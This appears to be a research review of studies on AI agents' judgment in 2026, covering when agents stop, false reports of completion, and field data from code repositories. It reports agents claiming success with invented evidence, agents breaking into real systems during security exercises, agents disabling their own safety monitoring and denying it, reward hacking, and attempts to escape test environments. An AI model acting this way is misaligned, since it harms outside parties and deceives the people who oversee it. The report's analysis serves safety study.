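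This suggests that recognizing a fault when asked and acting on it unprompted are different skills. A request for a review signals that there may be faults to find and provides a form to fill in. To act on the review, an agent has to decide which fault is fatal, compare a repair with a fresh start, and perhaps throw away days of work, all without being told when to do so. Tests like TASTE measure only the answer to a direct question, so a model could score well on them and still manage a project badly.

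The evidence for the gap has two weaknesses. Both papers deserved rejection, so an AI reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as perceptive. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had failed to answer the question, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found the same gap in a controlled test of newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents used data files to answer multiple-choice questions about which genes are active in which cells, after Zhang and Li had removed the evidence for the correct answer from the files. Each agent also had to report whether the data supported its answer. In 35% of these runs, the agent reported that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those it still gave the original answer. One agent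 noted that a gene was missing from the dataset and then chose that gene as "the only option left".

The test's format caused part of this gap. When Zhang and Li added an option to answer that the data were insufficient, agents in Claude Code gave the original answer less than half as often and remained as accurate on intact data. Agents may therefore act more readily on what they notice when the task gives them a way to do so. But they did not reliably recognize missing evidence either. In the other 65% of runs, they did not report it even though the task asked about it.

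Zhang and Li also altered the data to support a different answer, and the agents followed the new evidence in only 61% of runs. On the ten questions about genes, they followed it in 58% of runs with the real gene names and 93% with meaningless labels instead. The agents could evidently analyze the data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have overridden it.

### Other models, scaffolds and questions

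Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the earlier problems. This agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out ideas, and when the agent began to test one properly, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. It used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to data, but it also produced a negative result based on weak experiments. Its paper had badly formatted figures and no appendices.

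The study tested agents on only two questions, and an agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time. The low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation, but the graders knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also didn't compare the agents with people who had only six days, though lack of time cannot explain why the agents stopped exploring so early.

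Interpreting the logs also takes judgment. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two members of the team, reports more than 100 hours of log analysis. It acknowledges that both writers are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon automate AI research. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had got stuck on an early idea. The team plans to repeat the evaluations on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

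*Into the Unknown* (2026) covers more questions. Agents had to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories, in directions their authors had proposed. The results were unreliable and incomplete, and longer runs did not clearly produce better papers. The paper attributes these problems to lenient checking, too little backtracking and agents' habit of narrowing the task unprompted. Because people had chosen the directions, the agents failed at decisions that come up while carrying out someone else's idea.

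A better scaffold may help considerably. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) compares the shadow evaluations with ScientistTwo, a Google research system that also uses Claude Opus 4.8 for coding and experiments. ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 machine-learning problems, and nine human reviewers judged 33 of its papers to be on a par with accepted ones. But each problem came with a program that scored the result, so the system could check whether an idea had worked. The comparison could therefore mean that the OpenClaw scaffold held the model back, or that agents choose well when they get reliable feedback.

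Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own experiment, mostly with the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave groups of agents a topic or a whole field, supplied no scientific ideas and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the work they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. Until someone completes that review, the experiment is better evidence that agents can choose problems they can solve than that they choose important ones.

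### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, studied smaller projects in much larger numbers. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas of science, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a simulation of a material. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metals dissolved in a sample by adding chemicals and watching what happened, with too little of the sample to waste on redundant tests.

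Agents did very well on the simpler procedural tasks. But even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the chemical analysis and of a task that involved working out a molecule's structure. This roughly fits the claim that agents are strong at execution but weak at judgment.

To see how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, changes of belief and so on. Human experts who labelled 25 of the runs agreed with the model about as closely as they agreed with one another. The results were as follows:

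| Pattern | Share of labelled runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It made a claim that it did not test | 53% |
| It revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

These habits don't fully explain the failures. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks, where they did best, and in 60% of runs on tasks that required hypotheses. Someone following a reliable recipe can ignore many intermediate results without harm. The study also didn't label human scientists' work in the same way, so we can't tell how unusual a figure like 68% is.

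Another experiment gave agents the beginning of an earlier successful run, including its reasoning, actions and results. On procedural tasks, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the success rate. On chemical analysis, molecular structure and synthesis planning tasks, where later decisions depended on new evidence, agents improved only when they received almost the whole run.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds cannot fix this. In their statistical analysis of success, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. But they compared only two simple scaffolds, so the result is weak evidence about more elaborate ones. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. When a scaffold required it to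 link each change of belief to a piece of evidence, it completed the whole cycle from hypothesis to verdict. These links make the agent's reasoning easier to check, but an agent can record them without reaching better conclusions.

### Four attempts at an autonomous paper

Failures of judgment and execution are hard to separate in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026). Trehan and Chopra built a chain of six agents, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, to take machine-learning research from an idea to a paper. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of four attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper explaining why a plausible method for detecting attacks on chatbots does not work. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

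Trehan and Chopra list "implementation drift" among the main causes of all three failures, and weak scientific taste among the main causes of only one. Implementation drift means that the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one after running into a technical difficulty. In one project, the agent was supposed to combine a model of an environment with a planner that searches through possible futures. When training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps, the agent switched to a simpler, familiar method, which removed the idea the project was meant to test.

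Planning, execution and priorities all contributed to this failure. The plan came from another agent, which had recommended the experiment for six hours on one GPU even though it needed far more computing. The coding agent did not follow the plan, which looks like poor execution, but it had to give something up, and it put working code ahead of the research question.

Other mistakes were more clearly matters of judgment. One agent went on to test its hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published results, which made the comparison meaningless. Agents also reported success after obvious failures and described modest work as "seminal". They judged results from summaries an agent had written earlier in the project, not from the raw logs, so one overly optimistic summary could mislead every later stage.

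People supplied some of the missing judgment. They consulted the source papers' authors before choosing the four ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and helped tone down the claims in the final paper. Each idea had only one implementation, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often each kind of failure occurred.

*NeuriCo* describes an open-source research system of the same name and draws on 180 runs covering more than 60 machine-learning ideas. It concludes that agents "execute well, but they cannot judge research quality", which is almost exactly the claim this report examines. It lists honest reporting of null results among agents' strengths, as Kirgis and colleagues do, whereas Trehan and Chopra found the opposite with older models.

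### Designs that agents could not carry out

An older case seems to show the reverse of strong execution and weak judgment. In 2025 AI Digest, which runs a long-term demonstration called the AI Village, asked six agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents used GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had its own computer, and they worked together through a group chat for 30 hours over two weeks.

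AI Village's *Research Robots*, published in October 2025, describes a group of agents that decided to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. Opus 4.1 insisted on 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants, and Sonnet 3.7 described rooms and time slots that did not exist. The agents had no money for participants and no way to meet them. AI Digest stepped in because the plan promised payment and confidentiality that the agents could not provide.

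The agents then switched to an online survey and recruited 39 people, partly by posting on Twitter after AI Digest reminded them that they could. But they left out the experimental condition, the part that was supposed to differ between groups, so the survey could not answer their question. Some of the failures were in basic execution. Grok 4 could hardly use its computer, and Sonnet 3.7 sent recruitment emails to mostly invented addresses.

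AI Village concludes that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one. This overrates the design. If each of the 126 participants had taken part in only one of the 90 conditions, each condition would have had fewer than two people on average, too few to learn anything. A good design also has to be feasible for whoever will carry it out, and these agents planned for money and rooms they did not have. By contrast, the agents in the shadow evaluations left most of their money unspent.

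## Logs and incident reports on when agents stop

Whether the research agents were wrong to leave most of their money unspent depends on what more work would probably have gained them. An agent should make another attempt at a task as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost. If *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *V* is the value of success and *c* is the cost of the attempt, the agent should continue while

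*p* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is repairing the export button on the invoicing website. A working export is worth $100 to the site's owner, and each attempt costs $10 in computing and waiting time. The agent should try again whenever its chance of success is above 10%.

An agent that underestimates its chance of success may stop too early. Suppose a repair is worth $100, and each attempt costs $10 and has a 30% chance of working. An agent that keeps trying until it succeeds will need 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average, so it will spend about $33. If the agent puts its chance at 5%, it expects each $10 attempt to bring in only $5, so it gives up, and the owner misses an average net gain of about $67.

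Agents falsely report completion because they overestimate the work they have already done. Suppose an agent's fix has a 60% chance of working. Testing it on a large customer's account costs $5, and a false report of success costs the owner $50 in complaints. The test saves an average of $20 (0.4 × $50), well above its cost. But if the agent is 98% sure the fix works, it estimates a saving of only $1 (0.02 × $50) and skips the test. It then reports success, and 40% of such reports are false.

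Carrying on too long often starts with a reasonable estimate that the agent fails to revise. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the repair is possible with the agent's tools, in which case each attempt works 30% of the time. The first attempt has a 24% chance. After *n* failures, the probability that the repair is possible at all is

0.8 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> ÷ (0.8 × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup> + 0.2).

This is 40% after five failures and 32% after six. The chance that the next attempt works therefore falls from 12% to 9.6%, and the agent should stop after the sixth failure. An agent that still assumes the chance is 24% will keep trying until its money runs out.

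An agent can also make these mistakes when its estimates are right but its values are wrong. If it values a reported success as much as a real one, it has no reason to test the fix. If *c* doesn't include harm to other people, the agent will continue when it should stop.

### Reports of success after failed work

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark from the AI developer Apodex, shows how often agents claim to have finished. It has 300 scientific workflows, each with a fixed question, data and list of files to deliver. Apodex tested agents on 97 of them. In one workflow, the agent gets 18 microscope images of cells closing a gap. It has to measure the gap in each image, compare two groups, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if everything the agent delivers, scored together, gets at least 99.9 out of 100.

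Ten models attempted all 97 tasks in Claude Code, and 849 of the 970 runs did not pass. In 641 of those runs (75.5%), the agent's last message contained wording that claimed the task was complete. The agent said work was still in progress in only 13.

The 75.5% includes many runs that were nearly finished. In electrochemistry, for example, one agent averaged 94.9 out of 100 without passing any task. The count also relies on matching phrases, so it could include a message that called the analysis complete but mentioned a missing plot. But agents still claimed completion in 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50.

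A claim of completion is a crude statement of confidence, so these figures also show roughly whether agents' confidence matches their success. Agents claimed completion in about 750 runs, including about 109 of the 121 that passed (90.1%). So 14.5% of the runs with a claim passed, compared with 5.5% of the 220 without one. Since 12.5% of all runs passed, a claim of completion raises the estimated chance that a run passed by only two percentage points.

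Some of these agents may have honestly overestimated their work, especially as they could not see the reference answers, but inventing evidence is harder to excuse. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, and two people checked them and made the final decisions.

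In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered, so it was usually a response to failure rather than its cause. Making up a test result is worse than misjudging *p*. However, these runs used models from 2025, and the newer research agents described earlier showed no sign of hiding failed experiments.

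### Opposite faults in different agents

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines three faults in how agents stop. In premature termination, the agent stops before the task is fully done. In missed termination, it keeps acting after it has finished. In a step loop, it repeats earlier steps without making progress. Bi, Gao and colleagues planted these faults in successful runs, in roughly equal numbers, to test a diagnostic tool, so the paper can't show how common each one is. Other studies give rates, but they define the categories differently.

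In *Pairing Matters* (2026), which tests lightweight coding agents, loops and exhausted budgets account for 386 of 1,100 failed runs (35.1%), and wrong or incomplete fixes account for another 362 (32.9%). A sensible agent can also exhaust its budget on a promising approach, so an exhausted budget does not prove that the agent carried on too long.

*iOSWorld* (2026) gives clearer examples of both extremes, from agents that operate a phone and have at most 50 steps per task. In one setting, 60 of the 119 failures by Qwen3.5, an open model, were stuck loops. In one run, it made the same swipe 38 times in a row. GPT-5.4 correctly looked up the fare and arrival time for a ride, then stopped after eight steps, just before pressing the final "Request" button. The benchmark counts this as stopping too soon. But some users would want to approve the fare first, so the same pause could be good judgment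 under slightly different instructions.

Models can fail in opposite ways on the same benchmark. On the scientific coding tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a Qwen model used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts and spent an average of 48.5 minutes on each unsuccessful one. Claude Haiku never ran out of time and spent an average of only 7.7 minutes on each unsuccessful attempt, but 74.9% of its attempts ended with a result no better than the starting point. *ScienceIDE* points out that the way a run ended cannot show why the agent stopped. Haiku may have judged that it had finished or that further work was hopeless.

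In the same benchmark, 28.0% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. For those pairs, giving up after one failure would often have been a mistake. But an agent can decide to retry after a failure only if it realizes that it has failed.

Failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones. Much of the extra length arises because agents fail more often on hard tasks, which take longer anyway, and not because agents carry on too long. Across all tasks in *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), each agent's failed runs were between 14.0% and 111.9% longer than its successful ones. On 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, failed runs were only 10.0% longer.

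### How soon an agent could know

Whether an agent stopped too late depends on when it could have seen that it was failing. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each failed run. The decisive error came at a median of about step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. The runs had a median length of 27 steps.

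In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the folder. The command failed without printing an error, so the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did after the point of no return:

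| Main behavior | Share of failed runs | Share of all wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Eighty-two percent of the agents carried on, and the most wasteful of them had detected a problem but misdiagnosed it. They overestimated *p* in the stopping rule because they predicted that the wrong repair would work.

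The 82% is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems, because the point of no return is visible only in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues use the term for the step after which they saw no recovery, even if recovery was still possible. They also asked a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read runs only up to a certain step and say whether they had already passed this point. Of the runs that had, it identified 18.2% when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given the main requirements. Since an outside model missed most of these runs, the agent itself can hardly be expected to stop on time.

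*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) relies less on hindsight. It restarts failed runs from different points and counts how often the agent then succeeds, which measures *p* directly. In 47 failed coding runs, the decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through, and it was never the last step. In 40 of the runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent first edited the code. The other seven failed silently, usually when the agent submitted a patch that did not solve the problem. In most runs, the agent therefore had some warning, though often after the decisive step.

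An error message alone is no reason for an agent to stop. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and in *FrontierChallenge* tool errors were more common in passing runs (94.2%) than in the rest (80.7%). Successful and failed runs differ more in how agents respond to errors. In 37% of failed runs on Terminal-Bench, the agent responded to an error signal before the point of no return, compared with 92% of successful runs. This comparison exaggerates the difference because successful runs have no such point, so a response at any time counts. In failed runs, that point came a median of one step after the decisive error.

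### Tasks that cannot be done

An impossible task has a *p* of zero, so the agent should stop as soon as it can tell that the task is impossible. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built 1,036 such tasks from existing benchmarks. They ran three strong models on each original task, noted which tools every successful run had used, and removed those tools. For example, if all three models needed a payment tool to pay a bill, the new version had no payment tool. Two people checked 283 of the tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible.

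The table compares how often five of the nine models completed the original tasks with how often they wrongly continued on the impossible ones:

| Model | Original tasks completed | Impossible tasks continued |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

The models were similar at completing tasks but very different at declining them. Some of this difference may reflect how willing each model was to attempt tasks in general. The models had to decide whether each task was feasible before starting, so a cautious model could have lost points on the original tasks by refusing some it could have done. Carrying on used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as stopping early.

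The instructions told the models to consider whether the task was possible and gave them a signal for stopping. Agents rarely get such instructions in ordinary work, so they might continue even more often there. But continuing was not always a mistake. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 cases in which a model seemed to have completed an impossible task, and in 91 the model had answered without using any of the required tools. They suspect that the models had memorized some answers, since the original tasks are public.

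Models did much better when one planned and another acted. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of the impossible tasks. When it wrote the plan and GPT-OSS-120B carried it out, the pair continued on only 2.6%. Changing the acting model made a difference of only about 2 to 4 points, much less than changing the planner did. Cheng and colleagues think this is because a planner has to list the tools it needs before starting, which reveals any that are missing. Planning first also improved GPT-5.2's refactoring choices, so some poor decisions seem to happen because the model doesn't stop to consider the choice. A low rate is useful only if the planner still accepts possible tasks, since a planner that refused every task would score 0%.

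*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) distinguishes infeasible, ambiguous and trap tasks. Infeasible tasks lack something essential from the start, and an agent should name the obstacle. Ambiguous tasks are possible but unclear, because their requirements conflict or leave too much open, and an agent should point out the ambiguity. In trap tasks, the obstacle appears only during the work. Starting such a task is not a mistake, so the paper judges the agent only from when evidence of the obstacle was first available.

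An agent that pointed out every ambiguity would be useless, since almost any instruction about software leaves something unspecified. The agent can use the stopping rule to decide when to ask. Suppose a question takes $2 of the owner's time. If the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrongly who may open the export link, and a wrong guess costs $50, guessing costs $10 on average, so the agent should ask. If it has the same chance of getting the file's name wrong, and a wrong name costs $1 to correct, guessing costs 20 cents on average, so it should guess.

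### Agents that carried on into real systems

In all these tests, carrying on wasted only time and money, but in several security tests in 2026, agents carried on until they affected outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions did not say which systems the model was allowed to attack. They said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

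The four models went wrong in different ways. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly stating that its surroundings were simulated. An internal research model checked whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly decided it was a replica, but stopped at once when it later discovered its mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company because the fictional target had the same name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found that it could not abort its task, which an agent can do only if its scaffold provides a way, and then broke into outside systems.

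In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had withdrawn that view, and it now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness, in which it pursues a task even though this could cause harm.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar experience in July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. One model took 17 of the actions. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept harmful code. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said a configuration mistake had left the tasks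 without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions.

AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately about the attack, the model often said the attack would be harmful.

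In October, OpenAI described two incidents in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested this could be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

### Poor judgment, different aims or training

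An agent that carries on too far may have misread the evidence and so put the wrong estimates into the stopping rule, in which case it would have stopped if it had understood its situation. It may also have understood well enough but had the wrong values, giving too little weight to the harm. Researchers can tell these cases apart by making the evidence clearer and seeing whether the agent stops.

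Opus 4.7 seems to have shown poor judgment. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The research model stopped when it understood where it was, but this may have been luck, since that model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns.

Misreading the environment does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did. In reruns where Anthropic made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but only slightly less likely to attack. Other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when shown single pieces of evidence from the incident without the rest of the run. The model could therefore read the evidence correctly, but something about the task in progress seems to have distorted its reading. In several places it reasoned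 that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, which is irrelevant if the step would harm a real target.

AISI's replay supports the same conclusion, since a model that labels an attack harmful and carries it out anyway has the knowledge it needs to stop. The research agents that listed the fatal flaws in their papers and kept going also failed to act on faults they had recognized, though much less was at stake.

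These results suggest that Mythos 5 gave too little weight to harm to outsiders, but not that it had a hidden purpose. In Anthropic's incidents, the models pursued only the exercise and never worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 also stood down when the evidence was unambiguous, so it must have given harm some weight. Dishonesty is harder to rule out, because the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. AISI is more cautious on this point and says in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against ...".

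Training could explain either fault. If developers reward a model for finishing tasks, and nearly all of those tasks can be finished, training does little to teach it when to give up. The model may also learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some of its models cross boundaries more readily than others. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a simulated task that could not be solved honestly. That version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models ever did.

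But Anthropic's own search for a cause in training was inconclusive. Anthropic found mild forms of biased reasoning in training runs, but these did not become more common as training went on. On a separate test that scores biased reasoning from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 early in training and about 1.7 late. Anthropic also found that adding training on good conduct reduced the bias. Training for completion may well contribute to the problem, but the experiment with Opus 4.8 shows only that an exaggerated version of such training can produce it.

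An agent that misreads its situation needs better judgment or clearer information, but better judgment would do little for an agent that recognizes the harm and continues anyway. Counting every case of reckless persistence as poor judgment therefore makes agents seem less able to choose well than they are.

### From incidents to rates

We can't estimate from these incidents how often agents carry on too far. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because most of those runs probably involved neither a task without a permitted solution nor a route to outside systems. AISI's 10 runs out of 122 do give a rate, about 8%, but it applies only to two misconfigured security challenges run on the open internet with some safety filters switched off.

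Anthropic's simulations give much higher figures. When the only solution was outside the stated limits, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior in these runs. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use.

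The simulations are better for comparing models than for predicting behavior, and even the comparison depends on the test. Mythos 5 was clearly the worst in the security scenario. But in another set of tasks, which required the agent to break out of its test environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to do so in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

To estimate how often agents stop when they should in ordinary work, researchers would need a sample of everyday tasks, including those that turn out to be impossible or to require something the user has not allowed. They would also need to count the runs in which the agent noticed the problem and stopped, because incident reports don't cover those runs.

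## Field data from repositories and companies

Code repositories record sensible decisions as well as bad ones, so researchers can use them to calculate rates that they can't get from incident reports. Anyone can see how many changes a project accepted, how many it later undid and how often it released a new version. But a repository rarely shows whether the choices behind a change were good.

### What maintainers would merge

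In March 2026 the evaluator METR tested whether projects would want agents' code that passes automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from open-source projects. An agent receives the code and a description of the bug, and automated tests check whether its patch (a set of changes to the code) works. Four active maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

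The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Their decisions are therefore a noisy standard, like those of the two NeurIPS committees. METR adjusts for this noise by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes a score of 50%.

On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the share of patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. If *T* is the percentage that passed the tests and *M* is the percentage that maintainers would merge, then

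*T* − *M* = 34.9 and *T* − (*M* ÷ 0.68) = 24.2.

Solving these gives about 58% for *T* and 23% for *M*, or 33% after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject more than four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, a share METR describes as roughly half.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the fault, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the fault. Maintainers accepted few extra patches from Claude Opus 4, but more of its rejected patches failed only on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

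The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions therefore doesn't measure judgment alone. An agent may ignore a project's conventions because it made a poor design choice or because nobody explained them. A patch that leaves the fault in place or breaks something else is more likely a failure of execution or understanding. Fussiness about style does not explain the gap, since the results were very similar when METR also counted patches as successes if maintainers considered them more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

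The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing review, and it expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems. This is plausible, since listing kinds of bloat to avoid in the prompt made GPT-5.5's code much cleaner in SlopCodeBench. But METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

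The patches were also small. The human ones changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for large design decisions. The newest model dates from September 2025, so the merge rates are out of date. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that led the field at release.

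### Agents inside an established design

Some researchers have looked at whether the design of real projects got worse after agents started contributing. Ghimire and Damian, who checked the dependency rules that developers write for agents, also examined 7,480 commits (saved changes) made after the rules were in place. They counted a commit as agent-assisted if it had a visible trace of an agent, such as a line naming Claude as co-author.

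Agent-assisted commits broke a rule in 0.29% of cases (5 of 1,728), compared with 0.16% (9 of 5,752) for other commits. In one case, the new code imported a toolkit for drawing windows and buttons into a part of the program that was supposed to work without it. With so few breaks, the difference is uncertain. When Ghimire and Damian compared the two groups within projects, the odds of a break were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data fit anything from somewhat fewer breaks to ten times as many. They estimate that a reliable answer would take about 54,000 commits. Some of the other commits probably contain agents' code too, which makes the comparison less reliable.

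In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) measured whole projects instead of single commits. They counted architectural smells, which are patterns of dependency that make a system hard to change. In one common smell, two parts of a program depend on each other, so nobody can safely change either alone. They compared 74 Java projects that adopted agents with 77 similar projects that showed no sign of agent use, from six months before adoption to six months after.

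The number of smells was essentially unchanged, with an estimated rise of 1.1% and a range from about 8% fewer to 11% more. The amount of code grew 12.8% more in the projects with agents, so smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. This fall comes from the extra code rather than an improvement in architecture.

An earlier study that Larsen and Moghaddam used as a model found more damage at a smaller scale within the code. In 806 open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor, code complexity rose by 41% and automated code-quality warnings rose by 30%. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts, but they have not tested this.

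These results seem more favorable to agents than those from SlopCodeBench, where structure got worse in most runs. But Larsen and Moghaddam studied mature projects, where people had already made the main design decisions and could review new code. Their finding suggests that under these conditions agents can add to a design for six months without visibly damaging it. It does not show whether agents could have produced the design. Their analysis software also failed on some of the largest projects, and under the worst assumptions about those projects, smell density may not have fallen at all.

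### Twice as many pull requests

If agents often made bad decisions, a company that relied on them heavily should eventually have to undo more of its work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

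Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. A developer's own use of AI raised output by an estimated factor of about 1.5, according to He and colleagues. The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time, so it may have had other causes. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase was not statistically significant.

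The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but teams usually undo a change because it breaks something, and bad design can take years to cause trouble. Counting undone changes can also miss other problems. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026), which studied another kind of code, found that teams undid AI-written changes less often than human ones. But the AI-written code needed more rounds of automated checks before it was ready, and its computing use grew to 1.31 times the starting level, compared with 1.25 for human code.

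The company's human reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 89% of pull requests at first and 68% later, while the share checked by an automated reviewer rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which people left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. They approved about half without comment throughout.

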